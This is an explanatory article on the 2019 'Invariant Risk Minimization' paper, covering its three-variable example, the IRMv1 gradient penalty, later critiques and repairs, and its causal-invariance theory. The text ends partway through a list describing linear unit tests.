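# "Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019) by Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz: the method and its claims

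## What problem does the paper address?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training machine learning models on data from several sources, with the aim of keeping their predictions accurate on data from other sources. Martin Arjovsky, Léon Bottou, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Standard training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize its average error on the training examples. Arjovsky et al. argue that models trained this way learn every correlation in the examples, including those that exist only because of how the examples were collected, and then fail when circumstances change.

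Bottou first presented the work in May 2019 in a keynote at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, titled *Learning Representation with Causal Invariance*. He was then at Facebook's AI research unit and New York University; Arjovsky was also at New York University, Gulrajani at Google and Lopez-Paz at Facebook. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in July 2019, and its third and latest version followed in March 2020. It seems never to have been published in a journal or conference proceedings. The bibliography DBLP lists it only as an arXiv preprint, and Bottou's website lists it as a technical report, with a 2022 note that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem".

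In the paper, an *environment* is one set of conditions under which data are produced, such as a place, a period, a measuring instrument or an experiment. Each environment e has its own probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The *risk* of a predictor f in that environment, R^e(f), is its expected loss there, where loss is a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and label. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the data from all the training environments and minimizes the average loss on the pool.

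### Cows, camels and shuffled data

*Invariant Risk Minimization* begins with a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pastures and most of the camel pictures show deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to tell green landscapes from beige ones. The training error does not penalize this. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes detecting grass as a successful strategy when most cows in the data stand on grass, though it is not the intended one.

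The example of the cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). They gave cow photographs to a commercial image recognizer, which returned "cow" with confidence 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for one on a beach. Beyond this anecdote, they measured the problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest and tested it on nine others with the same kinds of animals. The error rate was 19 percent at the familiar locations and 41 percent at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 percent, but the ratio between them rose slightly. The background is therefore probably not the only cause, since lighting and camera type also differ between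 sites.

The correlation between grass and cows is an example of a *spurious correlation*, a relation between a feature and the label that changes from one environment to another. *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance* (Bottou, 2020) calls a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in future use. We may expect it to fail because of what we know about the subject, or because we have seen it fail in the past. To see it fail, we need data in which the correlation varies. Suppose that 80 percent of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90 percent in pictures from another. The difference is small, but it is a sign that the relation between "cow" and "green background" is not fixed. If the two sets are pooled in equal numbers, the figure is 85 percent and the variation is no longer visible.

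Bottou gives another example. A 2014 system for recognizing actions in photographs classified people near a phone as making a call. In still photographs that guess is usually right, since people tend to keep the pictures in which the call is happening. Film has a weaker form of the same bias, because some frames show the person just before or just after the call. When two sources have the same bias in different strengths, they give different regressions, and a learner could use the difference if it had access to it.

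Practitioners usually gather as much diverse data as possible into a single training set, according to *deep learning could reveal why the world works the way it does*, MIT Technology Review's account of the 2019 keynote. They then shuffle it, because most learning theory assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. MNIST, the standard benchmark of handwritten digits, is an example. In the original data, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the training and test digits came from two different populations, and the creators of MNIST mixed them, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructs the lost procedure. Digits by the first 250 of the 500 writers in NIST's test set went into the new training set, digits by the other 250 went into the new test set, and digits from the old training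 set filled the rest of each.

As Bottou puts it, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" Shuffling gives both halves of MNIST similar mixes of writers, so a model that does well on one will tend to do well on the other. But learning from the mixture alone cannot reveal which cues work for one population and fail for the other. The random order does no harm in itself. The problem is that common practice discards the record of where each example came from.

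Arjovsky and colleagues accordingly keep the environments apart, and they set a demanding goal, which is to find the predictor with the smallest value of

R^OOD(f) = the maximum of R^e(f) over all environments e in E_all.

OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning that the predictor has to do well on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. The set E_all contains the training environments and every other condition, observed or hypothetical, in which the same system of variables could occur. The authors suggest a world with the Sun switched off as a possible member. A predictor's score is its performance in the worst of these environments, however well it does in the others. E_all has to be limited, because no predictor could do well in every environment if the labels could change arbitrarily. The authors use causal theory to set this limit.

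### An example with three variables

The whole argument fits into a small structural equation model, that is, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its direct causes and noise:

- X1 ← Gaussian noise with variance s
- Y ← X1 + Gaussian noise with variance s
- X2 ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from X1, a cause of Y, and X2, an effect of Y that corresponds to the grass. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. In the wider set E_all, the equations for X1 and X2 can change in any way, but the noise in Y can change only in variance, and only within a finite range.

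Least-squares regression on X1 alone gives the weight 1 whatever s is. Regression on X2 alone gives s/(s + ½). Regression on both gives 1/(s + 1) to X1 and s/(s + 1) to X2, because X1 differs from Y by noise of variance s, X2 differs from Y by noise of variance 1, and the best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its noise variance. The regression therefore gives more weight to the effect, X2, when the link from cause to label is noisier.

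| Inputs used | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 | Mean squared error at s = 10 / s = 20 | Prediction when X2 = 1,000,000 (weights from s = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 / 20 | X1, as before |
| X2 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 / 0.98 | about 952,000 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 / 0.95 | about 909,000 |

Now let a new environment hold X2 at a million. Y does not move, because X2 is its effect and not its cause, so it stays within several units of zero. The rule that uses X1 alone is as accurate as it ever was. The other two rules are wrong by more than 900,000. Since X2 could as well be a billion, any rule with a nonzero weight on X2 has infinite worst-case risk, and by the same reasoning so has any rule whose weight on X1 differs from 1. Only the rule "predict Y by X1" survives. (Always predicting zero is also a stable rule, in the sense that no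 data are needed to fit it, but it is of no use to anyone.)

The table also shows that, in training, the rule that continues to work has eleven times the error of the full regression at s = 10 and twenty-one times at s = 20, so a method that ranks rules by training error alone will never choose it.

### Why four existing approaches fail on it

ERM is the clearest case. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives exactly the regression for s = 15, which puts a weight of 1/16 on X1 and 15/16 on X2. This rule fails even without a value as extreme as a million. In an environment with s = 0.1, its mean squared error is about 0.88, compared with 0.1 for a regression on X1 alone.

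Robust optimization is a more cautious approach that minimizes the largest error across the training environments instead of the average. In its general form, it minimizes the maximum of R^e(f) − r_e, where r_e is a baseline that stops a noisy environment from dominating. Proposition 2 of the paper shows that this is essentially ERM with the environments mixed in different proportions. The proof rewrites the problem as "minimize M, subject to R^e(f) − r_e ≤ M for every training environment". Under the usual regularity conditions for constrained optimization, the solution must then be a stationary point (a point of zero slope) of a weighted sum of the risks, with weights that are never negative.

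In the example, any such mixture acts like a single environment with s between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 always lies between 10/11 and 20/21, far from zero. If the baselines are zero, the robust rule is the regression for s = 20, which gives X2 even more weight than ERM does. If the baseline is instead the variance of Y, a choice from the earlier literature, the robust rule is the regression for s = 10.

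Bottou concludes from this that mixtures with positive weights can only interpolate between the available environments, and the future may lie outside them. He gives the example of a search engine on which some queries grow more popular every day, so no average of past days resembles next week. The rule that uses X1 alone is a stationary point of twice the risk at s = 10 minus the risk at s = 20. Robust optimization cannot produce this combination because one of the weights is negative.

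Domain adaptation, a family of methods for carrying a model from one data source to another, often looks instead for features that have the same distribution in every environment. Here that rules out the right answer, since the variance of X1 is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear combination of X1 and X2 with the same distribution in both is the one that is always zero. An appendix gives a second example, in which half the labels are positive in the source data and nine tenths in the target data, with nothing else changed. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions, and a classifier that is perfect on the source will label only half of the target data positive and get at least 40 percent of it wrong. (The appendix gives the accuracy as 20 percent at most, which looks like a slip for 60.) Ordinary training on the source data would have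 worked on the target.

The fourth candidate, invariant causal prediction (ICP), is the closest to IRM. Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen published it in 2016. ICP searches for a subset of the variables whose regression leaves residuals with the same distribution in every environment. The residuals from X1 have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so ICP rejects the true cause, and no other subset passes either. The example is a somewhat unfair test, because it deliberately breaks ICP's assumption that the equation for Y, noise included, stays fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues also object more broadly that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that a search among variables makes little sense when the variables are pixels. They want to learn a representation, the part of a model that turns raw inputs into features, on which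 the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In practice, they approximate this with a penalty on a gradient.

### When ordinary training may be enough

The paper ends with a dialogue between two graduate students, ERIC and IRMA, who suggest that the problem depends partly on where labels come from. In most supervised learning, people label inputs by looking at them. If they label consistently, the relation between input and label is nearly deterministic and the same in every environment, so IRMA concludes that ERM "has great chances of succeeding". She expects invariance to matter more when labels come from another source, as when the input is an X-ray and the label is the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

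The example of cows and camels does not fit this explanation well. People label the pictures by looking at them, and any annotator would still label a cow on a beach as a cow. By the students' own reasoning, the relation between pixels and label is stable, so the failure must have another source. ERIC suggests that the training pictures may not cover the cases that come up later, that there may be too few of them, or that the model may have too little capacity.

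In the paper's closing dialogue, IRMA explains that a network with more parameters than examples can fit its training data in many ways, and that the usual training procedures tend toward the simplest fit. Spurious features are often simpler than real ones. A large green texture, for example, is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. She also gives an artificial case with n examples and 2n input dimensions. Predicting from the cause takes weights of size one million, while predicting from the effect takes weights of a millionth or less, so a preference for small weights favors the effect. ERIC hopes that requiring invariance would correct this, but the paper contains no experiment on the case.

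IRM itself has trouble with models that have too little capacity. If Y is the square of X, and X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments, then the only invariant linear rule is to predict zero, even though X is the sole cause of Y. For such problems, ERIC advises us to turn down the invariance penalty and "fall back to good old ERM".

He also thinks ERM is especially useful in the realizable case, where some model in the class reaches zero error. The best invariant predictor then has zero error in every environment, so driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for it, though this may take data from a great many environments. Bottou went further in his 2020 slides, arguing that in realizable problems invariance follows automatically, up to the limits of a finite training set, and that the search for an invariant representation is "vacuous"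 because every representation qualifies. He noted that the three-variable example and the paper's main image experiment are both non-realizable, but that many real problems are realizable and for those "we need something else".

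## How does invariant risk minimization work?

In IRM, the full predictor is w∘Φ, a classifier w applied to the output of a representation Φ. (The paper calls w a classifier even when the task is regression.) Definition 3 defines invariance by saying that Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of environments if a single w, among all functions of Φ's output, minimizes the risk R^e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

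For the two most common losses this has a simpler equivalent. Under squared error, the best prediction from features with value h is the expected label given h. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best output for a binary label is its log-odds, which depends only on the expected label. So Φ elicits an invariant predictor exactly when

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment,

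for each value h that occurs in more than one of them.

In the three-variable example, X1 passes this test because the expected label given X1 = h is h at either noise level. X2 fails because the expected label given X2 = h is 0.952h in one environment and 0.976h in the other. The definition constrains only the expectation and allows the noise around it to change, so X1 passes even though ICP rejected it.

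A representation that throws everything away also passes, as long as the average label is the same everywhere. IRM therefore asks for low error as well:

minimize the sum of R^e(w∘Φ) over the training environments, choosing Φ and w,
subject to: w minimizes R^e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training environment e.

This problem has two levels, since each constraint is itself an optimization problem. To check a single candidate Φ, we would have to train an optimal classifier on top of it in each environment, then repeat the training for the next Φ.

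### From a constraint to a gradient

As a first step toward a practical method, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They add a term λ·D(w, Φ, e) to each environment's risk, where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, the method is ordinary training.

The choice of D is less obvious than it looks. Suppose that w is linear and the loss is squared error. The best classifier in environment e then has a formula, w^e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY], and the natural penalty is the squared distance between w and w^e. The authors try it on the three-variable example with features (X1, c·X2) and w = (1, 0), so that c controls how much of X2 the representation lets through. The right answer is c = 0. The best classifier for any other c puts the weight s/((s + 1)c) on the second feature, which makes the penalty

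(s/(s + 1))²·(1 + 1/c²).

At s = 10 this is about 1.7 when c = 1 and about 83 when c = 0.1, and it grows without limit as c shrinks further. At c = 0 it drops to zero. The smaller the trace of X2, the larger the weight that least squares needs to exploit it, so a method that follows the slope of this penalty will move away from the right answer. (The authors add that the penalty goes to zero for very large c. By the formula it levels off instead, at about 0.83 for s = 10.)

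To fix this, Arjovsky et al. avoid the matrix inverse. A linear classifier w is optimal in environment e exactly when it satisfies the normal equations of least squares, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. They therefore penalize the squared difference between the two sides. In the same test, this penalty equals s²c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

Training could shrink the new penalty toward zero without making the predictor any more invariant. If we divide every feature by a thousand and multiply w by a thousand, the predictions stay the same, but the penalty falls by a factor of a million. "Invariant Risk Minimization" prevents this by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. This loses no generality, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w.

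If w may be any fixed nonzero vector, it may be (1, 0, ..., 0), and then only the first feature affects the prediction. Theorem 4 confirms that a single feature is enough when everything is linear and the risks are convex and differentiable. Let v be the weight vector of the whole predictor. Then v splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in all environments if and only if

v·∇R^e(v) = 0 for every environment e.

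For a fixed representation Φ, changing w moves the predictor within a subspace that contains v. If v is the best point of that subspace in environment e, the gradient of the risk there must be perpendicular to the whole subspace, including v. Conversely, if the gradient is perpendicular to v in every environment, a representation with one feature can make the subspace the line through v. So w can be the number 1.0, and it only remains to check in each environment whether a slightly larger or smaller multiple of the predictor would do better.

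That question makes sense for any model and any convex loss. The result is IRMv1:

minimize over Φ the sum, over training environments, of R^e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ) at w = 1.0‖².

Φ is now the entire model, typically a neural network, and w is a fixed dummy multiplier. For squared error, the gradient is 2·E[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)], which is twice the violation of the normal equations. If the network has several outputs, the same multiplier applies to all of them.

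Training uses small random batches, and squaring the gradient from a single batch overestimates the penalty on average, because the average square of a noisy quantity includes its variance. "Invariant Risk Minimization" instead multiplies gradients from two independent batches of the same environment, which gives the right value on average. The paper's sample code splits each batch into its even-numbered and odd-numbered examples, averages the gradient over each half and multiplies the two averages. This estimate can be negative on a given step, even though the true penalty is never negative.

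### IRMv1 on the three-variable example

The paper gives no weights for IRMv1 on the example with noise levels 10 and 20, but the calculation is short enough to do by hand, and the figures below come from doing so. For a rule that predicts aX1 + bX2, half the gradient in an environment with noise variance s is

s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b².

If this is zero at both s = 10 and s = 20, then b² must be zero, and so a² = a. Only two rules therefore have no penalty in either environment, "always predict zero" and "predict X1". The first has a total risk of 60 and the second 30, so the risk term correctly selects the causal rule with only two environments.

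With a finite λ the answer is not quite right. Pooled least squares, the ERM rule, has a total risk of 1.875 and a total squared gradient of about 0.687. The causal rule has a risk of 30 and no penalty, so it scores better than pooled least squares only when λ exceeds about 41. Even then other rules score better still:

| λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Total training risk | Error when X2 = 1,000,000 |
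|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.063 | 0.938 | 1.9 | about 938,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.235 | 18.4 | about 235,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 28.5 | about 26,000 |
| Limit as λ grows | 1 | 0 | 30 | a few units |

The leftover weight on X2 shrinks only as (18.75/λ)^(1/3), so λ has to grow a thousandfold to reduce it tenfold. This is because of how the zero-gradient rules for the two environments meet. In the plane of weights (a, b), each environment's rules form an ellipse, and the two ellipses are tangent at the causal rule, in the direction that changes the weight on X2. A small step in that direction stays close to both ellipses, so the penalty grows only with the fourth power of the step, while the risk falls in proportion to the step. By the paper's worst-case standard, which lets X2 take any value, no finite λ is good enough for this example. A user who expects milder changes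 might find the third row acceptable.

The objective is also not convex, as Arjovsky et al. point out, so the result can depend on where training starts. In this example, for large λ, the objective has a second, local minimum very close to the rule that always predicts zero.

IRMv1's performance also depends on the scale of the problem. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, ran IRMv1 on a larger version of this example with randomly drawn true weights. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four of their settings when the weights were drawn so that the best regression weights were mostly near 1, but did worse than ERM in all four when the weights drawn were smaller. They suspect that IRMv1 does worse when the best weights are far from the dummy value of 1. In principle the dummy value should not matter, since Φ can absorb it. Part of the reason for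 the worse results with small weights may be that, with squared error, the risk scales with the square of the labels and predictions while the penalty scales with their fourth power, so the same λ enforces invariance less strongly when both labels and predictions are small.

### Rules that pass the test without being invariant

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the risk, whereas Definition 3 lets the classifier w be any function of the features. The paper acknowledges that this makes the IRMv1 test weaker. For example, a representation that is always zero passes because rescaling zero changes nothing, even when the average label is not zero and predicting a nonzero constant would do better. Arjovsky et al. expect the risk term to rule out such cases, but they leave open whether some non-invariant predictor could do well on both the risk term and the penalty.

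Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyzed an example with two binary features. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 and X2 are copies of Y whose signs are flipped with probability α and β, respectively. Only β changes between environments, so X1 is the feature to rely on. The training environments have (α, β) = (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment has (0.1, 0.9), where X2 usually has the opposite sign from Y. Kamath and colleagues compared ERM, IRM as stated in Definition 3, and a "linear version" that requires a gradient of exactly zero, which is what IRMv1 becomes as λ goes to infinity. They assumed unlimited data and exact optimization, and used half the mean squared error as the loss.

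| | ERM | Linear version | True IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on X1 and X2 | 0.69 and 0.25 | 0.63 and 0.33 | 0.80 and 0 |
| Loss at β = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Loss at β = 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Loss at β = 0.9 (test) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The test loss for ERM should apparently be 0.30, based on the predictor printed in the paper, but this doesn't change the order. The linear version relies on the unstable feature more than ERM does and performs worse on the test. As λ rises from zero, the weight on X2 increases, so a user who responds to poor results by strengthening the penalty makes them worse.

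When X1 and X2 are both 1, the rule predicts 0.956, while the expected label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When X1 is 1 and X2 is −1, it predicts 0.294, while the expected label is 0.385 in the first and 0.500 in the second. The expected label given the prediction changes between environments, so the rule violates Definition 3. But the first prediction is too high and the second too low, and in each environment the two errors cancel exactly in the average that makes up the gradient. Rescaling the predictions would not lower the risk in either environment, so the penalty is zero.

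Adding more environments of the same kind does not expose the wrong rule. For any fixed predictor, the gradient is linear in β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Further environments, even infinitely many, can therefore change only the risk term. The linear version still chooses the wrong rule if every training environment has β below about 0.28. It switches to the right one when the average β is between 0.29 and 0.71, but in that range X2 predicts the label poorly in training too.

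Bottou supplied a formula for when the problem occurs, in which a = 1 − 2α is the correlation between X1 and the label. Setting the gradient to zero for every β gives the two invariant rules and two others, which have weight 1/(2a) on X1 and ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)) on X2. These other two exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, so α must be below 0.146 (or above 0.854, where X1 is just as informative with its sign reversed). The problem therefore occurs when the stable feature predicts the label well. It does not occur in Colored MNIST, the paper's image experiment, where α = 0.25 and a digit's color corresponds to X2. With logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the same failure occurs for α below about 0.077.

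The harm in this example is limited, since all three rules put more weight on X1 than on X2 and therefore predict the same sign for every input. They differ in confidence, so the failure affects the loss but not the accuracy. Still, the two-bit problem is a simplified version of the one "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses to demonstrate its method, so it is hard to dismiss as contrived.

Kamath and colleagues also found that an exact constraint is fragile when the data are finite. They took three environments with α = 0.25 in which the linear version finds the right rule, and changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005, as sampling error might. The only rule that then satisfied the constraint in all three was "always predict zero". IRMv1 behaved much as before for small λ, but switched abruptly to the zero rule as λ grew. So λ has an upper limit that depends on the amount of data, while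 the three-variable example requires a very large λ.

### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix would be to test w against a richer class of functions than multiples of itself. Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring w to come within a small margin of the best classifier of any kind, but they say that finding a practical way to do this is an open problem. Later proposals have mostly kept the scalar w and changed what the penalty compares.

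Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, add a second penalty, the variance of the risk across environments. In the two-bit example, this picks out the right rule, because its loss is 0.18 in every environment while the wrong rule's loss varies with β. They prove that the combination recovers exactly the invariant predictors in all problems of this two-bit form. Their optimizer adjusts the weights of the terms during training, but the user still has to specify a preference among the terms. The default preference ratio is 1 to 10^10 to 10^12. On a version of Colored MNIST built to reproduce the failure, test accuracy rose from 76.8 percent with IRMv1 to 83.7 percent, where a perfect invariant model would reach 90. Most of the gain seems to come from the variance penalty, which reached 82.9 percent without IRMv1. The method also beat IRMv1 on all six datasets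 tested from WILDS, a benchmark of realistic shifts, and beat ERM on four of them.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, argue that the flaw is in the form of the constraint. For squared error, the scalar test requires E[Φ(X)·Y] to equal E[Φ(X)²] in each environment. Both sides can vary between environments, so the test doesn't compare environments with each other. Their method, MRI-v1, instead requires E[Φ(X)·Y] to be the same in all of them. For linear models this condition is linear in the weights, which removes the false solutions and the local minima. They prove that it eliminates every spurious feature if there are more training environments than spurious features and the environments differ enough. On a Colored MNIST variant with α = 0.1, MRI-v1 had a test loss of 0.29, against 0.47 for IRMv1 under the same optimizer, with nearly equal accuracy (90 and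 91 percent). On two standard image benchmarks, one of them drawn from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, neither method improved significantly on ERM.

Huh and Baidya go too far in concluding that no meaningful form of invariance can be stated for IRM once w is restricted, since the scalar test leaves only the causal rule and the zero rule in the three-variable example. But the repairs fail on that example. The causal rule has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a penalty on the variance of the risk penalizes it heavily. E[X1·Y] also takes the values 10 and 20, so the causal rule violates the MRI-v1 constraint, and the best rule that satisfies the constraint always predicts zero. Huh and Baidya do state that their method needs the distributions of the labels and of the invariant features to be constant across environments. IRM was meant to work without that assumption,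 which may be useful in cases like the three-variable example, where the noise changes between environments.

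## Does invariance reveal causes and guarantee performance in new environments?

IRM searches for rules that hold in the training environments, but its aim is low error in environments that nobody has observed. To connect the two, Arjovsky and colleagues assume that every environment comes from the same structural equation model. In symbols, each equation of the model is

X_i ← f_i(Pa(X_i), N_i),

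where Pa(X_i) stands for the variable's parents, meaning its direct causes, and the noise terms N_i are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which may not contain loops. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, for example by holding X2 at zero, and every intervention creates an environment.

The set E_all contains the environments that valid interventions can produce. Arjovsky et al. call an intervention valid only if

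- the causal graph still has no loops,
- the expected value of Y given its parents stays the same, and
- the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

Unlike ICP, IRM lets the noise level in Y vary, because this does not change the best prediction.

### Invariance in every valid environment

The paper's main causal claim is that a predictor is invariant across E_all if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and that both hold if and only if it predicts the expected value of Y given only Y's direct causes. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce the claim with "one can show" and give no proof.

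For squared error, a proof takes only a few lines because E_all includes environments that hold every input at a fixed value x. The best prediction in such an environment is the expected value of Y given the parents' values in x. An invariant predictor has to be optimal there too, so it must output that value at x, and this holds for every x. The same environments show that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case risk. If a predictor differs from the expected value by some amount at x, its risk is the noise variance plus the square of that amount, and a valid intervention can raise the noise variance to its maximum at the same time. The causal predictor's risk never exceeds that maximum.

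The claim holds only because E_all contains far more environments than any training set. In the two training environments of the three-variable example, "always predict zero" is invariant, since Y averages zero in both. Ruling it out requires an environment where Y has a nonzero average, such as one that holds X1 at 5.

With few environments, both causes and effects of Y can pass the invariance test. The two-bit problem from the previous section generates its stable feature X1 as a noisy copy of the label. Generating the label from X1 instead would give the same data in every environment, so invariance cannot reveal which of the two causes the other.

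Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out which sets of variables pass when the environments are limited and the equation for Y stays fixed. The set of Y's parents always passes, as does any larger set that adds only variables that Y does not influence. No other set passes if the environments meet two conditions: every set that contains a direct or indirect effect of Y fails, and every set that lacks a parent of Y fails. These conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, but separating them is useful because an experiment can meet one without the other. For example, if the environments change only the distribution of the causes, the causes together with an effect of Y will pass.

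The extra variables don't harm prediction, since they add no information once the parents are known. Patel's result therefore doesn't contradict the claim about predictors, but identifying the causes requires finding the smallest invariant set. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has similar conditions and also requires that spurious variables not exactly compensate for omitted causes. Tests for invariance can also be unreliable with finite data. In Patel's experiments, two natural tests wrongly rejected invariant sets 49 and 100 percent of the time, when the nominal rate was 5 percent.

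### Causation as invariance

Arjovsky and colleagues also take the philosophical position that invariance is the main feature of causation. To predict the outcome of an intervention, we need to know what it changes and what it leaves unchanged. They read Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning with causal graphs, as a way to work out which conditional probabilities an intervention leaves unchanged.

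Some stable relations are hard to draw as causal graphs. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and Newton's law of gravitation relates a force to two masses and a distance. It is not clear what causes what in either law, yet both hold across a wide range of experimental conditions. In images, pixels do not cause one another. The causal relations are between the things photographed, so Arjovsky et al. treat stable correlations in images as a proxy for them. *From Causal Graphs to Causal Invariance*, a page on Bottou's website, approvingly quotes a summary by Nisha Muktewar and Chris Wallace, which says that Arjovsky et al. "elevate invariance to the defining feature of causality".

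The gas law also shows what a causal graph would add. We cannot tell from the equation alone whether heating a gas will raise its pressure or its volume. That depends on whether the container is rigid, which a causal model of the apparatus would include.

Lopez-Paz (2026) extends the idea from causes to truth in *Against All Likelihood*, arguing that we should judge a statement by whether it stays the same under relevant changes of environment, and not by its probability under a single distribution. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. For example, in special relativity the length of an object depends on the observer's motion but the space-time interval does not, so only the interval counts as objective. The essay also cites Nozick's warning that Newtonian theory is false and predicts well only where it happens to agree with relativity. This is a problem for the 2019 paper's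 example, since Newton's law looked invariant for two centuries in almost every condition physicists could test. Invariance in the tested environments carries over to others only under further assumptions.

### Theorem 9

The paper states such assumptions for linear models. Its setting is

Y = Z1·γ + ε and X = S(Z1, Z2).

Z1 contains the stable features, and ε is zero-mean noise independent of Z1. Z2 may be correlated with Z1 and ε in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. The learner receives only X, a d-dimensional linear scrambling of Z1 and Z2 from which a linear map can recover Z1. The representation Φ is a d × d matrix of rank r, so it keeps r linearly independent combinations of the inputs and discards the remaining d − r dimensions.

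According to Theorem 9, Φ elicits an invariant predictor in all environments if and only if it does so in training, provided that there are at least

d − r + d/r

sufficiently diverse training environments. For ten inputs and rank 5, the formula gives 7. It gives 13 for rank 2, and 4 after rounding up for rank 8, so representations that keep more information need fewer environments. (The formal diversity assumption asks for strictly more than the formula's value, which would make it 8 for rank 5.)

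The proof works by counting dimensions. Let v be the weights of the predictor on X and v* the weights that give Z1·γ. In each environment, define

q_e = E[XXᵀ](v − v*) − E[Xε],

which is the amount by which v violates the normal equations of least squares. If the predictor is invariant, Φ must send every q_e to zero, so all of them lie in the d − r dimensions that Φ discards. The diversity assumption, called linear general position, is that for any wrong v these vectors span more than d − r dimensions. They cannot do both, so v must equal v*.

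Unlike the corresponding theorem for ICP, this theorem does not need Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention, and it allows the scrambling. Like ICP, it assumes a linear relation and noise that is independent of the causes.

Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that randomly chosen covariance matrices would almost never violate the diversity assumption. But real environments often differ in a structured way. If the environments of the three-variable example differ only in the noise level s, the assumption fails however many levels we include, because for any wrong rule whose two weights add up to 1, every q_e points along X2. Yet IRM finds the causal rule there from two environments, so the theorem's conditions are not necessary. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem "pessimistic", since two environments were often enough in their experiments. They tried to state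 a similar condition for nonlinear models and could not, so the paper has no nonlinear theorem.

### How many environments a linear model needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the rank of Φ has no connection to the IRM objective, so Theorem 9 motivates the method but guarantees nothing about its solution. They analyze a classification model with an exact threshold for the number of environments needed. The label y is 1 or −1. The stable features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c in every environment, and the d_e unstable features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_e, where μ_e changes between environments. The learner receives a linear function of all the features and has unlimited data from E environments.

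If E is greater than d_e, under mild conditions every nonzero predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the unstable features. If E is at most d_e and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

To illustrate the construction, suppose there are two unstable features with noise variance 1, and μ_e is (1, 0) in one training environment and (0, 1) in the other. Each feature predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. But their sum divided by √2 has mean 0.71·y and variance 1 in both, so the same classifier on top of it is optimal in both. This sum gives 76 percent accuracy, which is better than the stable features if they are weak enough to give only 69 percent. In a new environment with μ_e = (−1,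 −1), its accuracy is 8 percent. If this third environment had been in the training set, no combination of the unstable features would have had the same optimal classifier in all three.

With five stable and five unstable features, the threshold is six environments, close to the figure from Theorem 9. The two numbers differ more for data such as images, because the formula in Theorem 9 can grow with the number of pixels, while the threshold grows only with the number of unstable features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds, in a similar linear model, that fewer environments can be enough when the spurious variation has a low-dimensional or otherwise simple structure. It also finds that no amount of data identifies the stable features if the spurious shift is the same in every environment.

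Three of IRM's authors helped to test the method on problems of this size. Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, with Arjovsky, Bottou and Lopez-Paz among them, built three linear problems and a scrambled version of each:

- Example 1 is a larger version of the three-variable regression.
- Example 2 imitates cows and camels, with animal features a hundred times smaller than the background features.
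- Example 3 closely resembles Rosenfeld and colleagues' model.

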